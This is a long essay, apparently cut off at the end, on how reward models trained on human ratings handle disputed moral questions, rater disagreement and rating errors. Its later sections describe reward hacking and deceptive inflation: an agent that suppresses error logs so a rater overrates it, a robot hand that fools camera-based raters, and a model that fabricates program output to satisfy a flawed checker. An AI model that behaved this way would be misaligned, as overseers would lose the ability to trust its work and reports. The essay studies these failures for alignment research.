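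Other experiments have had people compare a model's answers with a philosopher's. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3 on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings, put the same questions to Dennett and the model, and asked experts on his work to pick out his answers. The experts did better than chance but made many mistakes. The experiment measured whether they could tell who wrote an answer, not whether the answer was correct. Philosophers who think Dennett was wrong about consciousness would presumably think a perfect imitation of him was wrong too.

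Dillion and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public to rate moral advice from GPT-4o and from the ethicist who writes an advice column in *The New York Times*. The readers rated the model's advice slightly higher, including for correctness, but even the correctness ratings measured only their impressions. Shekar and colleagues could at least compare their readers' impressions of medical answers with physicians' verdicts, however reliable those were. It is hard to say whose verdict could serve as the standard for advice about a difficult parent. A panel of ethicists is one candidate, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results give some reason to hesitate.

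### Wei Dai's pessimism

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, has argued since the early days of AI safety research that philosophy could be one of its hardest parts. According to Wei Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, a good long-term future depends on getting many philosophical questions right, and people find these questions hard to answer. *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* lists five ways this might still turn out well:

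- People solve the important problems in advance and program the answers into the AI.
- They solve "metaphilosophy", meaning that they come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that in instead.
- The AI learns to reason about philosophy from people, or from simulations of people.
- Everyone agrees to halt technological progress while people spend thousands or even millions of years thinking.
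- The AI remains under its users' control, and enough of those users care about philosophy to get the answers right eventually.

Wei Dai thinks something is likely to go wrong with each of these, given competition between developers, the difficulty of coordination and the risk that AI systems will corrupt people's values. Training on raters' judgements belongs mainly to the third. He explains his concern about it in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), which divides philosophical reasoning into three activities: proposing arguments, evaluating them, and changing how one thinks in the process, which affects later proposals and evaluations. A reward model learns something about how people evaluate arguments, but little about how a person would judge the same argument after another ten years of reading, because that change in thinking hasn't happened yet and can't be observed directly.

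Wei Dai also compares philosophy to a computer that can revise its answer forever. Even if the computer eventually settles on the right answer, an observer cannot tell whether it has done so yet. In mathematics, a proof can end the discussion. Dai suspects that no fixed number of rounds of argument would settle every philosophical question, which would also be a problem for supervision methods that rely on debate between models.

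Replies to Wei Dai's posts point to some weaknesses in his argument. One commenter asked whether people need to solve philosophy at all, or only well enough for a "pretty good future". Wei Dai conceded a significant chance that this won't be very hard, but didn't think it wise to rely on that. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was most optimistic about AI that stays under human control. He suggested that people could work on metaphilosophy with the help of such a system, which should be easier than working on it now. Wei Dai answered that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so if people have made little progress by then, the AI probably won't be much help.

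This last disagreement is about whether people can recognise good philosophical work from a system that is better at it than they are. Wei Dai hoped that metaphilosophy would allow an AI to distinguish good arguments from "merely persuasive" ones. A rater needs the same ability, and nobody has yet shown how to test for it on questions whose answers are disputed.

If Shah is wrong, the problem could grow as models improve. *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Wei Dai by the research organisation Forethought, discusses whether AI systems' philosophical competence must lag behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science. A lag seems quite likely if developers continue to train mainly on what they can check. Developers can also earn much more from a model that writes good code than from one that understands Newcomb's problem.

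### Carlsmith's more moderate view

Carlsmith shares some of this worry. In the 2025 essay, he groups philosophy with forecasting the distant future and certain political debates as "conceptual research", which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. He considers their record at this weak compared with the empirical sciences, though he doesn't believe they are hopeless at it. Parts of AI safety research are also conceptual in this sense. Bowkis and colleagues likewise count deciding which research directions deserve resources among the tasks that are hard to supervise.

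The later essay adds a reason why philosophy may be harder than the rest. Nobody can check a forecast about 2040 today, but people can check older forecasts and learn which methods worked. Philosophers can see that a consensus has formed, but that doesn't show it is right. In ethics, there may also be no right way to reason that every intelligent being would eventually discover. Carlsmith therefore sets a different standard, reasoning of the kind people would endorse on reflection, which he calls "human-like philosophy". Teaching this to a model might be more like raising it in a culture than teaching it science.

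Under this standard, a rater would be wrong about the pigs if they approved an answer they would reject after careful thought. "Accuracy" would then refer to something even if there are no moral facts independent of people, but it would be hard to measure. The delay in the 2015 experiment gave philosophers a little time to reflect, and they remained just as susceptible to order and wording, though years of reflection might do more. People might also reach different conclusions after reflecting, and Carlsmith accepts that someone would then have to say whose reflection counts.

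Carlsmith expects very capable models to know how people would want them to reason. His main concern is whether they will do so, especially where manipulation is at issue. People have only a rough idea of where honest persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and a model that can predict their reactions in detail will constantly face cases that nobody has considered. It can't always settle these cases by asking. Carlsmith imagines a model that knows a person will give opposite answers depending on how it words the question. Schwitzgebel and Cushman showed that researchers can already do this to professional philosophers, at least to some extent, by changing the order in which they present scenarios. If a developer trains the model on the person's reply, the training signal depends on how the model chose to word the question.

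Still, Carlsmith thinks people can exaggerate the importance of philosophy to AI safety. People don't need a subtle theory to see that an AI shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives, and raters can presumably agree on that. People often get philosophical questions wrong without disaster. Less may also depend on the answer when a question is so odd that the usual concepts don't fit, like the one about cellular automata.

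Readers of *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* on the forum LessWrong thought Carlsmith had understated the difficulties. One asked what would happen if AI systems became more competent than people in most areas but remained poor at philosophy, since by then it might be too late to stop. Carlsmith plans to use safe but philosophically limited systems to work on the harder problems, but he admits that manipulation may need to be addressed sooner. His view seems most vulnerable here, because the early systems would already be talking to the people who supervise them.

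### Judging the reasoning instead of the conclusion

If raters can't reliably judge a conclusion, they could judge how an answer reaches it. Bentham's Bulldog proposes that human philosophers grade AI systems on their philosophical skill, whether or not they agree with the systems' conclusions. The best systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan relies on graders recognising philosophy that is better than their own, which people can often do. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark for moral reasoning in language models, similarly aims to evaluate reasoning "more than outcomes", in the words of its full title.

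Two short arguments about the pigs show how far this can go:

| | Against the experiments | For the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Moral principle | It is always wrong to do serious harm to an animal that can suffer. | It is acceptable to harm an animal if nothing else will save many human lives. |
| Facts | These experiments do serious harm to pigs, and pigs can suffer. | These experiments harm pigs, and nothing else will save many human lives. |
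| Conclusion | The experiments are wrong. | The experiments are acceptable. |

Both arguments are valid, meaning that each conclusion must be true if its premises are true. The conclusions contradict each other, so if there is a single correct answer, at least one premise is false. If the factual premises are all true, which scientists could in principle check, any false premise must be a moral principle.

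A rater could use a rubric to check whether the conclusion follows, whether the facts are right, whether the answer states its moral principle openly and whether it deals with the best objection. With a little more work, both arguments could earn full marks. The rubric is still useful because it would penalise an answer that relied on false claims about pigs or hid its principle. But training on these marks would not steer a model towards either conclusion. Adding a criterion such as "the moral principle is correct" would bring back the original dispute, and the rater would be no more reliable on it than before.

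A possible middle course is to judge an answer by how it handles the implications of its principle. Philosophers test a principle by asking what it implies in other cases, and amend or abandon it if the results seem unacceptable. The principle against the experiments, for instance, might also forbid a painful operation that would save a whole herd, while the other principle puts no limit on the number of animals. Raters can probably agree that a good answer should address these implications. But to decide which implications are unacceptable, they have to rely on their verdicts about particular cases, and verdicts of this kind shifted with the order of presentation in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments.

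It is also unclear how well raters can judge an argument's reasoning separately from its conclusion. The physicians in the study by Shekar and colleagues rated answers lower when they knew an AI had written them, so people's ratings do depend on things they are not supposed to consider. Carlsmith's 2025 essay suggests an experiment in which researchers plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who don't notice them, and test whether assistance improves their judgement. Because the researchers know where the mistakes are, this would measure correctness rather than impressions. They could also plant the same mistake in arguments for opposite conclusions to test whether raters are more forgiving when they agree with the conclusion. Researchers could plant a faulty inference or an ambiguous word fairly easily, but to plant a false moral principle they would first have to decide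 which principles are false.

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that an ideal Kantian, who reasons from duties, and an ideal utilitarian might be equally good at philosophy. If so, grading systems on philosophical skill could make them more skilful without ever bringing them to agree. He hopes instead that enough competence will make the truth clear, as some competence in biology makes it clear that evolution is true, and that agreement between systems trained in different ways would be a sign of this. Such agreement would be evidence only if it had no simpler cause, such as training on the same books or to please the same graders. Forethought's podcast has discussed a related concern, that people might select against moral conclusions that seem weird to them and so lock in mediocre ones. For example, raters two centuries ago might well have marked down a good argument for giving women the vote.

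Grading only the reasoning loses more on some questions than on others. If there is no fact about whether a cellular automaton is alive, the rubric leaves out nothing that a rater could have got right. If God exists, the rubric ignores whether the answer is correct, which matters most. If correctness depends on a standpoint, a developer can name the standpoint in the question. Raters who understand utilitarianism can judge an answer about what a utilitarian should think of the pig experiments, even if they are not utilitarians. But a user who asks whether the experiments are wrong has not named a standpoint, so the model's answer will depend on whose ratings the developer used and how the developer combined them.

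## What a model learns when raters hold different values

If some raters think the pig experiments are acceptable and others think they are wrong, the reward model still gives one answer the highest score, and training pushes the language model towards it. The method used to fit the reward model to the ratings determines which answer that is, so nobody at the company has to decide which side should win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every preference training method is in effect a rule for making collective decisions, whether or not its designers thought of it that way.

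### The voting rule inside the reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the standard method ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the sum of the shares of raters who prefer it to each of the other answers.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When the reward model fits the comparisons as well as it can, every answer $y$ satisfies

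$$\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = \sum_{z \neq y} P(y \text{ preferred to } z)$$

The right side is the answer's Borda count, and the left side is the reward model's prediction of it. If the left side were smaller, raising $r(y)$ a little would improve the fit. The predicted counts equal the real ones, and an answer with a higher reward has a higher predicted count, so the rewards rank the answers in the same order as the Borda counts.

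The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, an equal chance of drawing any pair of answers, and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly.

Suppose raters compare three answers about the pigs:

- A: the experiments are acceptable whenever they advance medicine.
- B: they are acceptable only if nothing else will save many lives.
- C: they are never acceptable.

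Sixty per cent of raters rank the answers A, B, C, and forty per cent rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Share preferring it to A | To B | To C | Total | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.24 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 | 0 |

B gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer A to B and most prefer A to C. From these rewards, the reward model would predict that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when only 40% do. This error occurs because the model must fit all three comparisons with a single reward per answer, and B's unanimous win over C raises B's reward.

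Without C, the totals are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so A wins. Including C changes what the model learns, even though no rater ranked it first.

### When one of the answers is a compromise

Answer B is a compromise that no rater ranks last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda count tends to favour such answers over ones that a narrow majority supports and others firmly oppose. That may be a sensible way to treat a divided population, but critics of the rule complain that it rewards bland answers.

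The totals are not evidence of whether the experiments are right. If C is the correct answer, the model has learned a mistake because many raters found it tolerable. A compromise between two moral views isn't more likely to be true just because it lies between them.

B's lead also depends on which answers the raters saw, and in training a model usually writes those answers. C could be a clumsier version of B rather than a different moral view, and the totals would be the same, because B and C are next to each other in both rankings. Voting theorists call such near-duplicates clones. Language models produce a lot of them, and Borda count handles them badly, as Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*.

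Raters who understand the rule can exploit it. If everyone in the majority falsely ranks B last, the totals become 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C, and A wins. A also wins if only slightly more than a third of the majority does this.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. For them it is a small nuisance, but for the poorer minority it may determine whether they can afford college. The comparisons record only that most users preferred answers that didn't mention the grant, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. They also warn that giving more weight to strong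 preferences could give people with extreme views more influence.

The developer's handling of the data can change the rule, and with it the model's answer about the pigs. Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the reward model. This produces Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that training also respects majorities if a single rater labels each comparison.

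### Other ways to deal with the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had been told to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward model wasn't given the instruction each rater had followed, just as it wouldn't be given a rater's moral views. The researchers then tested it on pairs of replies to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25.1% of the time. A model that predicted a range, and scored each reply by the bottom of that range, did so 13.4% of the time. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

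Predicting the spread of scores did not help by itself, since the same model preferred the harmful reply 32.1% of the time when it used the average score. The improvement came from choosing cautiously, which is another rule for settling disputes. In the pig example, that rule would probably favour B, because 40% of raters put A last. This gives a minority something close to a veto, which seems right for dangerous instructions but is much harder to defend for every moral question.

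A developer can also choose whose judgement counts. With the rankings above, A comes first only if more than two thirds of raters support it, so a pool with 70% supporting A would produce a different model from a pool with 60%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that pooled ratings from an unrepresentative group of contractors don't amount to society's preferences. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) adapts sortition, the selection of people by lot, to make the raters resemble the US adult population. This helps only if US adults are the right population, which is not obvious for a model that people use worldwide. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that some groups could have their own models, though they worry that this could divide people and that the models could conflict with each other.

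Conitzer and colleagues mainly want developers to choose the voting rule openly. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks the same set of answers, a stated rule combines the rankings, and the developer trains on the result. But no voting rule is neutral. In their example with 23 voters and three options, Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs each produce a different winner. Majorities of these voters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so whichever option wins, a majority prefers another.

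One way to handle such a cycle is to let the model vary its answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a rule called a maximal lottery, which chooses probabilities so that no other option would beat the lottery on average. For those 23 voters, the model would give answer B 64% of the time, A 27% and C 9%. These probabilities reflect the division among the voters quite well, but a user who asks a moral question once gets only one answer and may not know that it was picked by chance.

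A developer can give a model a list of written principles, often called a constitution, and have it judge answers by them. This moves the disagreement to an earlier stage, when the principles are chosen. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), researchers trained one model on principles from the public and another on Anthropic's standard constitution. About 1,000 US adults proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, which led to a public constitution of 75 clauses. Anyone can read and criticise a list like this, which is an advantage over millions of unexplained comparisons. But *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that choosing principles this way is a kind of majority rule, since the model also follows them when it talks to people who rejected them. Principles that most people would accept can also conflict in particular cases, as "reduce suffering" and "save lives" do in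 the pig experiments.

### Two exercises at OpenAI

OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of up to 20 prompts chosen because the best behaviour was open to dispute. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

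Some of that agreement may come from the ranking model itself, because OpenAI had already trained it on human preferences. OpenAI adopted some of the changes the results suggested and rejected or postponed others. Its staff had to consider things the participants couldn't see, such as whether a permissive rule would allow political manipulation on a large scale. They didn't check the final proposals with the participants. The exercise concentrated on preferences the crowd shared and left disagreements for later research, so it offers little guidance on what to do when people are deeply divided.

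*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's follow-up, examines the reasons behind the rankings, using criteria that participants wrote or rated for each prompt. The cleaned dataset has 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria. One version keeps all the criteria, including those that contradict each other, and another keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt.

The researchers then asked 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, to rank fresh answers to 140 of the prompts. The answer with the higher score won a little over 60% of individual comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The scores better predicted the participants' combined ranking, matching it on about 75% of pairs. The researchers made that ranking by averaging each answer's position across participants, which is Borda count again. A score can evidently predict a group's average preference while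 predicting any one member's preferences poorly.

The shorter version also loses some of the disagreement. When the question was whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, some participants wanted arguments on both sides, while one criterion called for a clear, one-sided stance. The shorter version kept the request for pros and cons but dropped the one for a one-sided stance. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among their participants.

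### A fair procedure and a true answer

An election can give a government legitimacy even in the eyes of people who think the voters chose badly. A fair public process might do the same for a model. If the people it affects had a reasonable say in its principles, they have some reason to accept its conduct even when they disagree with it. But legitimacy doesn't establish that the model's answers are true, since even a representative and carefully run vote on the pigs could come out wrong.

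A company could also choose all the right principles and have no authority to impose them. According to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), the law professor Jonathan Zittrain noted that Anthropic openly accepts that its constitution does not come from the governed. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* credits Anthropic with resisting government pressure over the military use of its models, but argues that legislatures, treaties and the public should decide whether AI identifies bombing targets. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes that 100 randomly chosen citizens select three constitutions, and that companies adopt one of them to be eligible for federal contracts. That would answer the complaint about authority, but the citizens could still choose the wrong principles.

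Participants may misjudge even whether the procedure is fair. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 people helped divide a budget between AI safety priorities. In one version, an AI agent interviewed each person and then argued for them in a discussion with other agents. People rated this fairer than giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone, though most preferred to take part in the discussion themselves. But in a separate experiment with simulated people, agents instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less got more of what they argued for. People might consider a process fair without noticing that kind of advantage.

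*Position* (2026) starts from correctness instead, arguing that raters' preferences are not a reliable moral standard. It proposes that developers first set a fixed moral minimum and accommodate different values only above it, and acknowledges that this would rule out many preferences people have. Some minimum seems necessary, since few people would want a model to treat slavery as an open question because a survey found some support for it. But somebody has to decide where the minimum lies, and the dispute about the pigs is partly about whether harming them falls below it.

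Many developers would rather have the model present several views and let the user choose. Conitzer and colleagues suggest listing the two or three positions that best represent what people think. The objection is that a balanced answer also takes a stance. Someone who believes the experiments are plainly wrong will think it treats a serious wrong as a matter of opinion. Whoever decides which views to include has also already judged which ones are respectable.

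The objection is right that a balanced answer isn't neutral, but such an answer can still be better than a one-sided one. People who disagree about pigs can agree, for their own reasons, that a model should set out the main views. A balanced answer also lets users reach a different conclusion from the raters. This argument is weaker where one view is clearly mistaken, because balance then misleads.

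Describing every view also works only while the model is talking. Anthis and colleagues first had agents write general policy statements on behalf of simulated people, and all 1,000 discussions ended in the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The researchers switched to dividing a budget because money for one priority has to come from another. A model that helps a laboratory decide whether to approve the pig experiments is in the same position. It can describe every view, but the laboratory will either run the experiments or not.

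## Random and systematic rating mistakes in training

Raters who share the same values still make mistakes. Some are slips, such as a tired rater clicking on the wrong answer. Others recur because most people find a certain kind of flawed answer convincing. Slips do fairly little harm to training, but when most raters make the same mistake, the model learns it as if it were something people want.

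### Slips shrink the differences between answers

The InstructGPT formula for predicting raters' choices is an example of the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. The main methods of training on preferences all depend on it, as Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, write it with an explicit term for noise:

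$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))/s}}$$

Here $r(y)$ and $r(y')$ are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, measured by the rater's own standards. The noise scale $s$ is a positive number that sets how often raters choose the answer with the lower reward. If $s$ is close to zero, they almost never do, and if $s$ is very large, they choose almost at random. Setting $s = 1$ gives the InstructGPT version.

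The formula therefore allows for mistakes, especially between nearly equal answers. But it assumes that, for every pair, raters choose the better answer at least half the time.

Now suppose that slips reverse a share $\varepsilon$ of all verdicts, whatever the answer. If a share $p$ of raters would otherwise approve an answer, its recorded approval rate is

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

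If raters flip 20% of their ratings at random ($\varepsilon = 0.2$), approval rates of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.74 and 0.26. The gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.48, but the better answer still has the higher rate. This holds for any $\varepsilon$ below one half, because the flips multiply the gap by $1-2\varepsilon$, which is then positive. At one half, every answer has an approval rate of 50% and the ratings contain no information, and above one half the order reverses.

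Slips still raise the cost of collecting ratings, because in this example a developer needs about six times as many to measure the smaller gap with the same relative precision. A developer who knows the slip rate can also undo its effect on average, since $(0.74-0.2)/0.6 = 0.9$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a training method that makes a correction of this kind. The correction divides by $1-2\varepsilon$, so it fails when the slip rate $\varepsilon$ is one half.

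Nobody knows the slip rate very well. The same guide gives a range of 5–20% for most real cases, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% for HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons. Part of that 39% may reflect differences in raters' values rather than mistakes. Mistakes are also more common on some prompts than on others, so *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the chance of a reversed preference depend on the content of the two answers. The majority choice on a given pair is still correct as long as fewer than half of the raters get that pair wrong.

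Experiments mostly show that training tolerates random errors. Aouad and colleagues used a large reward model in place of the raters and added Bradley–Terry noise, which changed 33.6% of its 300,000 labels. The results still improved with more comparisons, along the same kind of curve. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of training in which an automatic checker marks the answers. In one, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. But another model collapsed when they reversed only 30%.

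### A mistake that most raters share

Suppose 70% of raters prefer a polished wrong answer to a plain correct one. To match their choices, the Bradley–Terry model must give the wrong answer a reward that is higher by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. More ratings make this estimate more precise but don't remove its bias toward the wrong answer.

The damage depends on how hard the developer optimises. Suppose a model's answers to some kind of question are of three types:

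| Type of answer | Share of the model's answers | Raters who approve |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 80% |
| Plainly wrong | 40% | 10% |
| Wrong but convincing | 10% | 85% |

The simplest way to optimise is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Assume that the reward model has learned the approval rates perfectly. It then picks a convincing error if there is one among the $n$ answers, a correct answer if there isn't, and a plainly wrong one only if there is nothing else. The chosen answer is correct when the sample contains no convincing errors and isn't made up entirely of plainly wrong answers:

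$$\text{accuracy} = 0.9^n - 0.4^n$$

| Answers sampled ($n$) | Correct | Plainly wrong | Wrong but convincing | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 65% | 16% | 19% | 69.8% |
| 3 | 66.5% | 6.4% | 27.1% | 76.9% |
| 4 | 63% | 2.6% | 34.4% | 79.9% |
| 8 | 43% | 0.1% | 57% | 82.8% |
| 16 | 18.5% | 0% | 81.5% | 84.1% |

Approval rises all the way down the table, while accuracy peaks at three samples and then falls well below where it started.

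An extra sample improves the result when all the earlier answers were plainly wrong and the new one is correct, and worsens it when the best answer so far was correct and the new one is a convincing error. Moving from one sample to two adds 20 percentage points to accuracy through the first case and removes 5 through the second. Moving from three to four adds 3.2 and removes 6.7. The gain shrinks because it soon becomes rare for all the earlier answers to be plainly wrong, while each new sample still has a 10% chance of being a convincing error.

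The mistakes that remain are also the hardest to catch. Best-of-four selection raises the share of wrong answers that are convincing from 20% to 93%. Bowkis and colleagues likewise argue that, in AI-written research, optimising for approval concentrates the errors among those that reviewers are least likely to notice.

The overall error rate does not show this problem. Raters in the example misjudge 22.5% of the model's answers. If they made the same number of mistakes at random, they would approve 77.5% of correct answers and 22.5% of wrong ones. The reward model would then always rank correct answers above wrong ones, and best-of-16 would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

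An average over all wrong answers can mislead in the same way. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a rule for training with an unreliable checker. The model improves if the checker approves correct answers more often than wrong ones, drifts if the rates are equal, and gets worse if the checker approves wrong answers more often. Raters in the example start out approving 80% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones, but once selection has removed the plainly wrong answers, they approve 85% of the wrong ones that are left. The rule uses one average approval rate for all wrong answers, so a developer who applied it only at the start would expect steady progress.

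Developers usually adjust the model instead of sampling many answers each time, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model limits how hard they optimise. If the penalty has strength $\beta$, the ideal result of training multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. When the reward is the approval rate, a fairly strong penalty of $\beta = 0.2$ gives 78% accuracy and 80% approval in the example, while a weak one of $\beta = 0.01$ gives 3% accuracy and 85% approval. A developer who could see only the ratings would therefore choose the weak penalty.

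### Overoptimised reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this kind of rise and fall in models of the GPT-3 generation. Enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the raters and counted its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels and optimised answers against them. The true score first rose and then fell, even as the small models' own scores kept rising. For best-of-$n$ sampling it followed the curve

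$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here $d$ measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model normally writes, $a$ is the initial rate of improvement, and $b$ sets how quickly the harm grows. The true score peaks at $d = a/2b$. Gao and colleagues chose the curve using results with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

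They attribute most of the decline to answers unlike any in the small reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the model might keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the problem. In their experiments, the drift penalty had much the same effect on the true score as stopping the training early.

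Later work by Aouad and colleagues examined how much a developer can gain from a given amount of data. They measure drift by $K$, the square of the distance $d$ above. With $M$ comparisons, the best achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\ln M, K)}$. The developer should therefore allow more drift only as $\ln M$ grows, and the returns from extra comparisons diminish quickly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only about 40%.

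In the original experiment, the labels were right by definition, and the errors came from reward models that had learned them imperfectly. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not capture the further problem of labellers choosing answers that only appear to be what they want. The convincing errors in the worked example are a case of this problem. The reward model in that example predicts approval perfectly, so making it larger or giving it more ratings wouldn't help. A less precise model might even do better. If it couldn't detect the difference between 80% and 85% approval, it would choose at random between correct answers and convincing errors, and best-of-16 would be right 83% of the time.

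### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can check every answer, and deliberately made the checker unreliable in different ways.

| Error added to the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower, usually with similar final accuracy |
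| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower, because the model has to drop the format |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

Gupta and Joshi report 64.3% accuracy with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. The model could open with "Certainly" and then do the sum properly, so it kept some of its skill but had little incentive to improve. With "python", it learned to write a program that it couldn't run and then make up the result. Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse completely even when the checker initially approved very few wrong answers.

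Human raters' mistakes are less mechanical than approving an answer because of a single word. But the experiment separates the pattern of errors from their number, which is difficult to do with people.

Some systematic errors do not grow in training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) used real software tests that let some faulty programs through, and the share of such programs did not increase in any of its experiments. On average, the tests still distinguished good code from bad. This is reassuring about ordinary gaps in tests, although in one run close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs.

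### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater who reasons well may still approve a wrong answer because they can't see what the model did. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robotic hand trained with feedback from people who watched it on a flat screen. It was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the problem mathematically. In one example, an agent has to install CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics cards, and the rater sees only a log. A successful installation appears in the log and a failed one produces an error message, but the agent can add a short instruction that discards error messages. An empty log could then mean that the installation failed or that the agent never tried it.

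In an invented example, a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −5, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0. Half of all attempts succeed. The rater trusts the agent and, on seeing an empty log, thinks there is only a 10% chance that there was a failure, so they value an empty log at −0.6.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value as the rater sees it |
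|---|---|---|
| Tries and shows any error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries and hides any error | 0 | 2.7 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.6 |

Training on this rater's judgements teaches the agent to hide errors. The agent would learn to show errors only if the rater thought that more than 83% of empty logs hid a failure.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. An agent shows it if it makes the rater overestimate its work more than the truly best behaviour would, and looks better than that behaviour as a result. The definition concerns the rater's beliefs and doesn't require the agent to intend anything.

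Suspicious raters cause the opposite problem, overjustification. The agent gets the rater to underestimate it less, but does worse work in the process. For example, when an agent installs NumPy, a mathematics package, the log normally stays empty if all goes well. A rater who suspects that an empty log means the agent skipped the job will reward it for printing pages of detail, even though the rater would rather not read them.

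Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two must occur whenever the behaviour that looks best is not truly the best, and the truly best one doesn't look best. Let $J$ be a behaviour's true average value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average value as the rater sees it. If $E^+$ and $E^-$ are the average amounts by which the rater overestimates and underestimates it, then

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-$$

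Switching from the truly best behaviour to the best-looking one raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ grows. Then either $E^+$ must rise, which is deceptive inflation, or $E^-$ must fall, which is overjustification. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log. It also assumes that the developer has unlimited comparisons, so more ratings would not solve the problem.

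A developer who knew what raters saw and believed could account for their mistakes. Lang and colleagues did this with simulated raters, and the agent learned the best behaviour in three of four cases where ordinary training had failed, though they attributed one of the three to luck. But when a CUDA installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the agent would have hidden errors, so a developer can't tell from ratings of the log which kind of agent the rater would prefer. Real raters' beliefs are also much harder to determine than those of simulated raters.

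### What the argument needs

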